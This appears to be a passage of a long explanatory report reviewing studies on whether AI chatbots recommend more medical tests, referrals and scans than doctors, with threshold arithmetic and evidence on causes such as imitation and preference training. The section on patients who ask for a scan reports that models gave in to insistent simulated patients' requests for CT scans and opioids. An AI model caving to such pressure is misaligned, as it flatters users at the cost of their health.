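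But The ASCO Post reports that in advanced cancer, the doctors departed from the guidelines and treated the tumour directly when the patient's liver still worked well. Those patients were healthier to begin with, so they might have lived longer under either treatment. The comparison therefore can't show that following the models' advice shortened anybody's life. It does show that doctors can have a good reason to depart from a guideline, so a check that counts an order as correct because a guideline supports it may be wrong.

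### Are doctors a sound yardstick?

Even a perfect record of the doctors' plans would be a poor guide to which tests patients needed if doctors often order the wrong ones.

The doctors' plans may not be a reliable standard for judging which tests were necessary. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) write that care for the same condition has long varied widely between clinicians, despite decades of efforts to standardise it. Dranove and Garthwaite accept that some of this variation may reflect patients' preferences or doctors' skills, but describe a broad consensus that part of it is poor decision-making. They also note that doctors who earn a fee for each service have an incentive to treat too much. The study compared each AI plan with one doctor's plan, and another doctor might have written a different one. Averaging over 200 visits evens out differences between individual doctors, but it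 doesn't correct for habits they share.

Habits the doctors share could make their $97 too high or too low. If doctors overestimate the chance of disease, as the surveys of practitioners suggest, some of their own tests were unnecessary and the AI systems added more. If they overlook patients who need a test, some of the AI systems' extra tests were worth doing.

Doctors can make both mistakes at once. Dranove and Garthwaite cite work by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, who studied testing for heart attacks in emergency departments in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021). They trained an algorithm on patients' records to predict each person's risk of a heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

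Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced the same difficulty as the cost study. When a doctor and an algorithm disagree, the doctor may be wrong, or may know something that isn't in the record. So they looked at what happened to the patients. Doctors tested patients with low predicted risk, who did not benefit, and sent home patients with high predicted risk, some of whom went on to have serious heart trouble or die. If the doctors had known something reassuring about the untested patients, those patients should have done better than the algorithm predicted.

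As a further check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during hospital shifts with more testing to those who arrived during shifts with less. Patients do not choose which shift they arrive on, so the two groups should be similar, and a difference in their outcomes is more likely to come from the testing. This comparison also pointed to both over-testing and under-testing.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a certain test. Doctors test 100 people, but only 60 of them need it, so 40 are tested needlessly and 40 who need the test don't get it. An AI system recommends the test for 300 people.

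| | Tests | Needed | Not needed | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| AI system that finds everyone in need | 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| AI system that adds only needless tests | 300 | 60 | 240 | 40 |

Both AI systems recommend three times as much testing as the doctors. One would prevent 40 missed diagnoses but add 160 needless tests, while the other would prevent none. A study that measures only the number and cost of tests would not show this difference.

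An AI system could improve on doctors' testing for heart attacks, but chatbots would not necessarily do so. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's algorithm learned to predict what happened to patients, whereas a chatbot learns mainly from text. None of the five tests in the chatbots' usual panel diagnoses a heart attack. Offering everyone the same blood tests would not correct the under-testing, because that requires identifying the few patients at high risk.

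Some more direct evidence suggests that language models and similar systems notice things that clinicians miss. In a virtual urgent care clinic, evaluators judged 77% of an AI system's recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians', according to Clinical Lab Products. The Jerusalem Post reports that the two received the same score in 68% of cases, while the AI system did better in 21% and the physician in 11%. One advantage of the system was that it followed guidelines more strictly, which sometimes means recommending less, such as not prescribing antibiotics for a virus.

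*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in 362 of 1,469 visits to Kenyan primary care clinics, or about a quarter, a language model gave helpful guidance that the clinician did not follow. Clinics in the United States differ in staffing and in the diseases they see, so we can't assume the same share there. But in both settings, treating the clinician's decision as correct would have counted some good advice as an error.

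### What a decisive check would need

The easiest improvement would be to have several doctors judge each added order. The researchers could combine the doctor's and the AI system's orders for a patient into one list, with the same wording and in random order, so that the reviewers couldn't tell where an item came from. The reviewers would mark each item as needed, reasonable or unnecessary, and note anything missing. The researchers could then calculate the share of orders judged unnecessary and add up their price.

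Missed tests should be scored as well as unnecessary ones, because a system can avoid all unnecessary tests by recommending nothing. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) scores both kinds of mistake in advice on whether patients need self-care, a visit, or tests and referrals. It counts harmful advice, which wrongly gives or withholds care, separately from needless escalation. The physicians did well on both measures, while most of the language models escalated more often. This makes it more likely that much of the $217 was unnecessary, though the two studies used different cases.

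The uniform list matters because experts may favor an answer for its format. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, evaluators seemed to prefer the models' structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. The local general practitioners averaged 4.02 out of 5 for leaving out irrelevant content, but 3.38 for including important content. A long AI plan could score higher on including important content simply by mentioning everything.

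Even with a uniform list, experts who read only the notes would lack information the treating physician had. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans. Academic physicians later reviewed some of the notes. Neither group of physicians knew which plans had AI help.

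The academics rated the AI-assisted plans higher, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The people who judged the cost study's "nearly a fifth" may also have been too generous if they had only the notes.

Abaluck and colleagues also gave patients laboratory tests for common conditions, so they could check whether a recommended test would have found anything. The language model's feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia that were negative. The health workers did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. These results come much closer to showing that added tests were unnecessary than any comparison with a doctor's plan could, but they cover only a few conditions at two clinics.

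For rare but serious illness, researchers would have to follow many patients. Suppose doctors' usual plans lead to a dangerous missed diagnosis in 1% of patients, and the AI systems' extra tests would halve that to 0.5%. A trial that randomly assigned patients to one kind of plan or the other would need about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that chance and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Among 200 patients, the same benefit would amount to one missed diagnosis fewer, which nobody could distinguish from luck. A trial could manage with fewer patients if it counted more common events, such as infections confirmed in a laboratory, but it would then say less about the rare illnesses that doctors most fear missing.

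## Do other studies also find that AI recommends too much?

Most other studies also find that AI recommends too much. In tests on emergency visits, online medical questions, simulated consultations and cancer cases, AI systems recommended care that doctors thought unnecessary. But in October 2026, the same month as the cost study, researchers in Israel reported that six leading models nearly always advised against a test when the patient did not need it. This seems to contradict the cost study, but much of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked the systems to do.

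### Yes-or-no decisions

Christopher Williams of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues published an early test using emergency department records in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Healio's *‘Overly cautious’ ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) summarises it. They sampled 10,000 of 251,401 visits for each of three decisions: whether to admit the patient to hospital, whether to order a scan and whether to prescribe antibiotics. Two versions of ChatGPT read the doctor's notes on symptoms and examination, then made the decision.

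GPT-3.5-turbo was 24% less accurate than physicians, and the newer GPT-4-turbo was 8% less accurate. Both tended to recommend intervening, which led to many false positives.

The 8% is an average of three very different results. GPT-4-turbo was 25% less accurate than physicians on admissions, 5% more accurate on antibiotics and only 4% less accurate on scans, which are the closest of the three to the tests in the cost study. Like the cost study, this study used doctors' real-life decisions as the standard, and the researchers acknowledged that the notes may have lacked some of the information behind those decisions.

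*Sense and Sensitivity* recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience instead of relying on one treating doctor. Three of them read each case separately, and the majority answer counted as correct. The cases included questions that people had posted on Reddit, summaries of cancer patients, and exam-style descriptions of skin disease. Five AI systems answered the same yes-or-no questions about self-care, visits, and tests or referrals.

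On the cases as originally written, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. Yet most of the five systems were more likely than the physicians to escalate care needlessly. A system can match doctors' overall accuracy and still recommend too much if more of its mistakes involve recommending extra care.

The physicians had an advantage, though. The study's design suggests that their own answers counted towards the vote that decided what was correct. If so, at least two of the three were right on every question by definition, and an average of 90.5% means they split two to one on about 28% of the decisions. One of the three doctors would probably have made some of the same "needless" escalations as the AI systems.

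The extra escalation also didn't reliably make patients safer. On the questions about visits and tests, a version of DeepSeek-R1 often had high rates of both needless escalation and harmful advice. Qwen2.5 escalated less than several other models on the question about self-care, but gave more harmful advice when the researchers reworded some of the cases.

That rewording matters for patients who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot. The researchers used GPT-4o to make some of the messages more emotional or more anxious while trying to keep the medical facts the same. On the emotional versions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's fell by 16. Needless escalation also often increased.

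Changing a case's tone might have accidentally changed its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 still lost 19.5 points on the question about tests and referrals, and Qwen2.5 lost 15.6, while MedGemma, Google's medical model, hardly changed. The cost study gave its systems clinical notes, which are usually flat in tone. A frightened patient could well get a longer list of tests for the same complaint, at least from some systems.

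All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. The yes-or-no format also doesn't measure how much extra care the models recommended, since one blood test and ten scans both count as "yes". *Sense and Sensitivity* therefore supports the direction of the cost study's result, but doesn't test whether the ratio of three is right.

### Consultations and cancer plans

Yafei Si and Gang Chen of the University of Melbourne ran a test closer to a whole consultation. *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* (2025) describes how they presented simulated patients with common symptoms to ERNIE Bot (a widely used Chinese chatbot), ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and compared the results with those of primary care doctors. Each case had an expected response. For a middle-aged patient whose chest felt tight after light activity, a good consultation would cover risk factors, include an ECG and consider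 angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. For a younger patient who wheezed after exercise, it would confirm asthma and lead to an inhaler.

Si and Chen report that all three chatbots diagnosed the patients more accurately than the doctors, but recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases and inappropriate medicines in more than half. For the wheezing patient, a chatbot sometimes suggested antibiotics or a CT scan, neither of which the guidelines support. Older and wealthier patients were more likely to get extra tests and prescriptions, which is hard to defend when patients with the same symptoms differ only in income.

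The 90% figure is the most alarming in this literature, but it is hard to interpret. It counts cases, so a single needless blood test makes an otherwise excellent plan a failure. A short list of expected tests would also raise the percentage, because any test not on the list can count as unnecessary. Si and Chen write that the chatbots were "far more likely" than doctors to suggest unnecessary tests, but their article gives no rate for the doctors and doesn't make clear whether the 90% applies to all three chatbots or only one.

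Still, finding both better diagnosis and more unnecessary tests suggests that missed diagnoses don't fully explain the excess testing. A chatbot may correctly identify asthma and still recommend a CT scan.

AI systems also recommended too much when a hospital tried them on current patients. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) worked with the tumour board at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. A tumour board is a meeting where surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists and other specialists agree on a plan for each patient. The researchers gave the details of 17 patients to two models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The board made its own decision first, then read the models' advice and could change the plan if the advice included something important.

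OpenAI's model had a marked preference for PET-CT, an expensive scan that uses a radioactive tracer to help locate cancer in the body.

| | Patients out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Had a PET-CT before the meeting | 1 |
| Board recommended a PET-CT | 1 |
| gemma-3-12b considered a PET-CT | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b mentioned a PET-CT among its recommendations | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b wanted a PET-CT before it would recommend anything further | 5 |

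No patient is counted in both of the last two rows, so gpt-oss-20b mentioned the scan for 13 of the 17 patients. For seven patients, it suggested more examinations without clearly recommending a treatment. Some board members objected that the model should have given a plan for each possible scan result, because a patient with cancer can lose time while waiting for another scan.

Only Google's gemma-3-12b, the model that recommended far fewer PET-CTs, caught something useful that doctors had missed. Its advice mentioned an unexpected finding on a patient's CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to the plan. This suggests that a system can find what doctors miss without recommending many tests. But it is only one patient, and board members also flagged potentially dangerous information more often in gemma-3-12b's advice (27% of ratings) than in gpt-oss-20b's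 (17%).

The Mainz results also complicate the idea that AI plans cost more because chatbots write longer answers, since the model with the shorter answers recommended more scans. The researchers asked both models to stay within 100 words. The typical answer was 105 words from gpt-oss-20b and 256 from gemma-3-12b. With 17 patients and two small models, the study can't establish how often AI systems over-recommend in cancer care. However, Buhr and colleagues cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4 also proposed significantly more examinations than doctors did for 20 patients with head and neck cancer.

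### Choosing Wisely as an exam

Dean Ariel, a family doctor at Clalit Health Services, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the Israeli study, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Blizovsky (2026) describes its design in a Hebrew article for the Israeli science site Hayadan. The team built 225 clinical scenarios around 15 recommendations from the Choosing Wisely campaign, which publishes advice about what doctors should avoid. In some scenarios the patient needed no intervention. Parallel versions added details that justified the test or treatment.

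This gives the *Annals* study something that the cost study lacks, which is an answer key covering both kinds of mistake.

The six models did well on both. Swan reports that they advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%. Gueta (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, presents the first result as a 5.4% rate of recommending unnecessary care. That is nine times the rate at which the models wrongly advised against necessary care, so even in this study they leaned towards more care.

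Most of the mistakes concerned a few disputed topics. Ariel told Swan that the models were "stumbling primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate". The models recommended unnecessary ECGs in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients. They recommended unnecessary ultrasound scans in 42.8% of cases where the patient had a small thyroid nodule (a lump in the thyroid gland) found by chance.

Most of the mistakes involved ECGs and thyroid ultrasounds, according to a rough calculation. If each of the 15 recommendations carried equal weight, their error rates would add up to 15 × 5.4 = 81 percentage points. ECGs and thyroid ultrasounds account for 28.3 + 42.8 = 71.1 of those. The other 13 recommendations, which cover settled questions, would share the remaining 10 points, for an average error rate of about 0.8%.

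The models also differed sharply. Laban warned that chatbots could give conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of unnecessary testing from below 10% to 80%. The 80% must refer to a particular topic or set of cases, because one model with that rate over the whole study would have pushed the average for all six above 13%, even if the other five had never made a mistake. A person who asked about that topic could get opposite advice depending on which chatbot they used.

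A 5.4% error rate can still produce a lot of unnecessary care when few patients need the test. If 50 out of 1,000 patients need it, a model with these error rates would recommend it for nearly all 50, and for about 51 of the 950 who don't. About half of the tests it recommended would be unnecessary.

Swan gives no figures for doctors on the same scenarios, so it is hard to tell whether doctors would do better or worse than 5.4%. ABIM (2026) offers a loose comparison from a study of its own knowledge assessment for internists. Among patients of the highest-scoring quarter of physicians, 28.6% received at least one of 25 low-value services, compared with 31% among patients of the lowest-scoring quarter. These figures don't show whether doctors or AI are more restrained, because they count patients who received any of the 25 services, whereas the *Annals* figure of 5.4% covers one decision at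 a time. A model that made a mistake in 5.4% of decisions would make at least one mistake for about 28% of patients if it made six independent decisions about each.

### How both October results can hold

The explanation that follows is an inference from how the two groups set up their tests, and neither group tested it directly.

In the *Annals* study, the researchers chose a test or treatment and the model had to judge whether the patient needed it. In the cost study, the systems wrote open plans, so they had to decide for themselves which tests to mention. An open plan offers many more chances to include something unnecessary. If a system considers n tests that a patient doesn't need, and wrongly includes each with probability e, the chance that the plan contains at least one unnecessary test is

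1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to three error rates from the *Annals* study.

| Chance of wrongly including each test | 5 tests considered | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (settled topics, estimated above) | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 5.4% (average) | 24% | 43% | 67% |
| 28.3% (ECG in low-risk patients) | 81% | 96% | over 99% |

TechTarget reports that in the cost study, the systems added tests in 45% to 79% of the visits where the doctor had ordered none. An average error rate of 5.4% would produce that range if the systems considered 11 to 28 tests per patient, which is plausible for a general checkup. An error rate like the one for ECGs would produce it with only two to five tests. So a system could score 94.6% in the *Annals* study and still add an unnecessary test to most of its plans.

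The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they are not. The cost study found that the same five blood tests kept appearing, which suggests that the systems add them as a group. If all five always appeared together, at the ECG rate, only 28% of plans would contain an unnecessary test. Independent mistakes would also produce a different unnecessary test for each patient and would not explain why a complete blood count kept appearing, so something must make these tests easy to include.

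One likely reason is that published advice rarely tells doctors to leave out routine blood tests. Choosing Wisely recommendations usually name a specific test in a specific situation, such as a scan for ordinary back pain. Some do concern routine blood work. For instance, the Society of Hospital Medicine advises against repeating blood counts and chemistry panels in hospital patients whose condition is stable. But a model that had learned that rule would not necessarily apply it to a clinic patient with a sore shoulder. Choosing Wisely has been public since 2012, so the advice behind the exam probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Much of the usual panel may not be covered by such advice, which leaves the model to assess whether the individual patient needs each test.

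The older studies suggest that this matters more than the format of the question. Williams's emergency study and *Sense and Sensitivity* also used yes-or-no decisions, and most of their systems still tended to recommend more care. If judging one decision at a time were enough to make a system restrained, their results should have been closer to those of the *Annals* study. Both older studies used earlier models, so progress could explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the cost study was also published in October 2026 and all 24 of its systems recommended costlier care than the doctors.

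More than half of the extra cost in the AI plans ($111 of $216) came from referrals to specialists. Accounts of the *Annals* study describe it as covering tests and treatments. A model could therefore score well in that study by turning down unnecessary MRIs and still send too many patients to neurologists.

The two studies also define "unnecessary" differently. The researchers wrote the *Annals* scenarios so that the right answer followed from published advice. The cost study compared each AI plan with one doctor's choices, so part of the apparent conflict could disappear if specialists judged some of the added tests reasonable.

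Researchers could check this explanation fairly easily by asking the same systems for an open-ended plan for each of the 200 patients, then asking about each proposed test by name in a new conversation. If the explanation is right, the systems would advise against many of the tests they had recommended, and would reject scans covered by well-known advice more often than routine blood tests.

### Patients who ask for a scan

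Neither October result shows how an AI system responds when a patient insists on a test. The systems in the cost study read notes and did not interact with patients. Gueta reports that the *Annals* researchers did not test how AI responds to insistent patients either. Yet Ariel considers patient pressure one of the two main sources of excessive care, along with clinicians' uncertainty and fear of missing something. He gives the example of a person who has had stomach pain for two weeks and wants a colonoscopy that isn't medically justified. A colonoscopy involves anaesthesia and can injure the bowel.

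*SycoEval-EM* (2026) partly addresses this question by having simulated emergency patients try to persuade models to give them what they want. On average, the models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The gap persisted across model families and methods of persuasion. The researchers suggest that the models give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed ones, since the dangers of opioids are obvious while those of an unnecessary scan are easy to overlook.

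Ariel has a similar impression. He told Gueta that models have become much better at resisting pressure when they recognise a potential danger, but that a patient can still eventually persuade them to change their advice. The difference between the 44% and the 5.4% makes the 94.6% a poor guide to what happens when an anxious person keeps asking. But it doesn't measure the effect of pressure, because the two figures come from different models and different cases.

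### Harm from care left out

Recommending less is an improvement only if the system leaves out what the patient doesn't need. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems recommended wrong actions and omitted right ones in 100 real cases where a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Each action received three ratings, which covered whether its benefit outweighed its harm and how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor took it when it was wrong or omitted it when it was right.

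The researchers then scored 31 AI models. Depending on the model, about 9% to 22% of cases contained at least one error that could have caused severe harm. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main safety risk is what the models fail to recommend.

That reading is fair for the severe errors but less so for the others. When mild and moderate errors are included, omissions made up only 50.2% of harmful errors. The rest were recommendations the models should not have made. Part of the 76.6% also comes from how the benchmark works, because choosing actions at random would have produced 63.9%. An unnecessary blood count will seldom be rated as severe harm, so we can learn little from the severe errors about the kind of testing that drove up costs in the NEJM AI study.

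Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system that only offered reassurance. It would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any of the real models. These cases were difficult enough that the patients' doctors had asked a specialist for advice. A reassurance-only system would presumably do better in the cost study's sample, where doctors ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits.

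The number of harmful errors a model made depended on which actions it chose, and had no significant relationship with how many it recommended. The average ranged from 5.1 to 14.4 actions per case, depending on the model.

Two of the benchmark's other scores show the trade-off more clearly. Completeness is the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Restraint is the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value, excluding actions that the specialists considered plainly wrong. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint, at 69.3%, and the lowest completeness, at 28.2%. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, the two scores had a strong negative correlation of −0.69, and overall safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint.

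The benchmark also compares AI systems with doctors who had only the same written case, a comparison the cost study lacked. Ten internists worked through 30 of the cases, using medical references and internet searches but no AI. The average model scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the internists on completeness, meaning it included more of the necessary care. Restraint did not differ significantly, so the models did not recommend a detectably larger share of doubtful care.

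This suggests that part of the gap in the cost study comes from comparing a system that had only a note with a doctor who had met the patient. The evidence is weak, because a study with ten doctors and 30 cases could easily miss a moderate difference. Restraint also measures the proportion of recommendations that are doubtful, not their number or price, so if a model recommended twice as much of everything, its score would stay the same but its recommendations would cost twice as much.

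## Why would an AI system recommend more tests than a doctor?

A doctor and an AI system can agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about whether to order a test, because the decision also depends on how bad it would be to miss the disease and how bad it would be to test someone who is well. The cost study tried some different prompts but did not otherwise investigate why the AI plans contained so much. The proposed explanations rest on a few experiments with other tasks and a good deal of guesswork.

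### How likely must a disease be?

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, set out the standard way to think about this choice. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of acting if the patient is ill, and H the harm of acting if the patient is well. On average, acting brings a benefit of p × B and a harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when p is above

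H ÷ (H + B).

"Acting" originally meant treating the patient. As a simplification, the same formula works for a test if B is the value of finding the illness and H includes the cost, the discomfort and any cascade.

| Benefit (B) compared with harm (H) | Test if the risk is above | Patient with a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as large | 20% | No test |
| 19 times as large | 5% | No test |
| 99 times as large | 1% | Test |
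| Harm counts for nothing | 0% | Test, like everybody else |

Nobody has to be wrong about the 2% for two people to reach opposite decisions.

Pauker and Kassirer's full method has two thresholds, because a doctor can also treat without testing. The test in the first section has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If treatment is worthwhile above a 20% chance of disease, and the test is free and harmless, then testing is useful only when the chance of disease beforehand is between about 1.4% and 70%. Below 1.4%, disease is still too unlikely to treat after a positive result. Above 70%, the doctor would treat even after a negative result, so there is no reason to test. Any cost or harm from the test narrows the range at both ends.

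An AI system could recommend too many tests because it overestimates the chance of disease or gives too little weight to the harm of testing. It could also list tests without considering either.

### A miss against a false alarm

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the threshold formula to check how models weigh the two kinds of mistake. They gave four models the records of 768 women, which included details such as age, blood sugar and body mass index, and asked each model to label each woman's risk of developing diabetes HIGH or LOW. The models were two sizes of Qwen-2.5 and two of Llama-3.1. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and examine their inner workings.

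When the prompt contained nothing about costs, all four models labelled most of the women HIGH, including 88% to 98% of those who had or developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not. This looks like a low threshold, but "high" has no fixed meaning here. Someone might reasonably call a 20% chance of diabetes within five years high.

The researchers then told the models how much worse one mistake was than the other, using ratios of up to 20 to 1 in each direction. The formula gives a threshold of about 5% when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 95% when the reverse is true. The number of HIGH labels should therefore have changed greatly. The results for the two directions were separate but close together in the two larger models, and did not form distinct groups in the two smaller ones.

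Liu and colleagues also raised each penalty from 2 times to 20 times and checked whether the answers moved the right way. They tried three wordings on each of the four models. Only two of the 12 combinations passed in both directions, both of them larger models with the original wording. With another wording, which compared a "missed diagnosis" with an "unnecessary alert", the larger Qwen model's answers moved towards LOW as misses became more serious.

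The models contained the information they needed. A simple statistical method applied to their internal activity could tell which mistake the prompt had made more serious, and could rank the women by risk about as well as standard prediction methods do. But the models did not reliably combine these two pieces of information.

The formula can describe a chatbot's answers, but we shouldn't assume the chatbot has a fixed ratio of, say, 99 to 1, because a change of wording may shift those answers. Just telling the four models that the two mistakes were equally bad moved all of them towards LOW. This would make sense if they treat misses as worse by default, though any mention of false alarms might have had the same effect.

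This is the most direct evidence on how models weigh the two errors, but it bears only indirectly on the cost study. The four models are old and fairly small, they answered in one word without reasoning first, and they were labelling diabetes rather than ordering tests. Models also don't always lean towards more care. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases.

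### No examination and no return visit

An AI system that has only a note may estimate the risk differently from the doctor who saw the patient. Suppose both favor testing when the chance of disease is above 2%, and the facts in the note put it at 4%. The system recommends the test. The doctor also notices a reassuring sign that is four times as common in well people as in ill ones. This lowers the odds from 4 to 96 to 1 to 96, or about a 1% chance, so the doctor doesn't order the test.

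But an examination can also raise concern. In a large group of patients with a 4% risk on paper, examinations would lower the risk for some and raise it for others, leaving the average at 4%. If the threshold for testing is 2%, the system tests all of them and the doctor tests only some. If it is 5%, the system tests none of them, while the doctor still tests the few who look ill. Missing information therefore leads to extra tests only when the threshold is below the risk on paper. It can increase the cost of testing at a low threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold would be low.

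The doctor can also see the patient again, which lowers B. If a disease missed today would never be found, B might be 99 times H, for a threshold of 1%. If the patient is coming back in two weeks anyway, B is only the benefit of finding the disease two weeks sooner. For a slow disease that might be 9 times H, which raises the threshold to 10%. An AI system can recommend a return visit, but in the cost study it wrote one plan and could not add a test later.

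The evidence for this cause is indirect. The best of it is Wu and colleagues' small comparison with internists who had only the written case. Researchers could easily test the effect of waiting by adding a sentence to each note saying that the doctor will see the patient again in two weeks.

### Learning from medical text

A language model first learns to predict text, so its medical advice begins as an imitation of what people have written about medicine. Textbooks list the possible causes of a symptom, including rare ones. Case reports favour surprising diagnoses. In their notes, doctors record the tests they ordered but seldom mention the ones they decided against. A model has therefore probably processed many more sentences that suggest a test than reject one.

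Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, makes a broader argument using statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. A model trained mostly on online discussions of side effects would probably emphasise side effects, while one trained mostly on guidelines would follow the guidelines. Neither model's training would have used what happened to patients who took the drug. Imitation can reproduce good decisions if the people imitated made good decisions, but it provides no independent way to check whether they did.

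Dean Ariel, the family doctor who co-led the Choosing Wisely study, told Swan that models learned from clinical literature, "including our less disciplined habits". But he also thinks they largely learned restraint from it. Medical text contains both habits, so training on it could lead a model to recommend more tests or fewer.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely AI models' preventive care priorities match doctors'. In a 2017 survey, 137 doctors said which preventive services they would discuss with two invented patients. The researchers gave the same survey to seven models and had each one answer as 137 doctors whose age, sex and experience matched the original group. The match was close, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order.

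The models also copied doctors' tendency to neglect advice on diet, exercise and weight, even though such advice can add years to a patient's life. In short visits, 38% of the doctors were likely to bring up these subjects, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors. So a model prompted to play a doctor can exaggerate doctors' habits as well as copy them. The survey results had been public since 2020, so the models may have learned from them directly.

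However, the copying in this experiment didn't lead to more care. When the doctors disagreed about a service, the models usually left it out. In the *Annals* study, by contrast, the models recommended too much on the disputed topics.

A simpler problem with imitation as an explanation is that a system that copied doctors' plans perfectly would produce plans that cost about as much as theirs. Imitation could raise the cost from $97 to $314 if textbooks and case reports influenced the system more than doctors' notes did, or if the system exaggerated what it copied. Either is possible, but none of these studies measured it.

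### Training on what people prefer

After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further using people's judgements of its answers. Weisenthal describes this as a balance between pleasing users and staying close to the original text. In simplified form, the training tries to maximise

S − λ × d,

where S is the user's satisfaction with the answer, d is the distance from what the model would have written by imitation alone, and λ is a number that sets how much the distance matters. The patient's health does not appear in the formula. It affects the result only if users are more satisfied with advice that would make patients healthier.

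People who rate a care plan can easily notice a missing thyroid test, but not the false alarm that the test would have caused three weeks later. If they reward thoroughness, training on their ratings will produce more thorough plans. Evaluators in the study of frontline healthcare in low-resource settings may have rewarded thoroughness, since they seemed to prefer models' comprehensive answers to clinicians' shorter ones.

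Researchers often suggest this explanation without testing it. *Sense and Sensitivity* mentions training for helpfulness, harmlessness and human preferences as one possible reason models escalated care needlessly, but its experiments did not vary the training.

Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, are more confident. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 40 questions about European blood pressure guidelines, and a physician marked 97 of the 120 answers correct. The researchers saw a tendency towards aggressive treatment among the mistakes, which they call a "safety bias" and link to safety training.

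Polus and colleagues give the example of a 61-year-old woman with diabetes and slightly raised blood pressure. They say the guidelines call for three months of lifestyle changes before any drug. Claude recommended starting a drug at the same time as the lifestyle changes, which fits the bias they describe. But they also list ChatGPT's answer as an example, even though it recommended confirming the reading and improving the patient's lifestyle before starting drugs. Even if the bias is real, a study can't show that safety training causes it without comparing models with and without that training.

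Caution can also make an answer vague. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' advice with recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care. The advice differed from the recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements, though newer models matched the panel much more often. When researchers turn a vague answer into a list of orders, it can look like a recommendation for extra medical care.

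To test this explanation properly, researchers would give the same notes to one model before and after preference training and count the medical tests in its plans. Until they do that for care plans, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### No bill, queue or complaint

A doctor who orders a needless test has to read the result, explain any incidental findings and make time for the follow-up. An AI system does none of this work. In the threshold model, this work adds to H, so leaving it out lowers the threshold. But some doctors earn a fee for each service, so they don't always have an incentive to hold back.

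Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks machines "spring-loaded to optimize care for every individual" would put the health system on a path to bankruptcy (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*). Optimizing care for each individual could explain why a system would recommend an expensive scan with a small chance of helping. It is a less convincing explanation for a cholesterol test in someone with a sore throat, because even a free test can cause a false alarm, and a system that did what was best for each patient would take that into account.

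Wachter also says that companies build patient chatbots "to be sticky", meaning that they keep people coming back. Recommending tests might help with that, because people could return to ask about the results. The cost study provides no evidence for this, because each system responded to a clinical note rather than to a patient.

The survey by Avnat and colleagues offers some evidence that time limits reduce the number of services doctors and AI models would discuss. It described each patient's visit in two versions, a 40-minute appointment and a shorter one with five minutes for prevention. Across the groups of respondents, the median number of services they were likely to discuss fell from 11.5 out of 13 to 4 for one patient, and from 9 out of 12 to 4 for the other. Doctors and models reacted similarly. The shorter lists were also better chosen, since the estimated gain in life per service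 rose from 1.1 to 1.4 years for the first patient and from 1.3 to 1.8 for the second.

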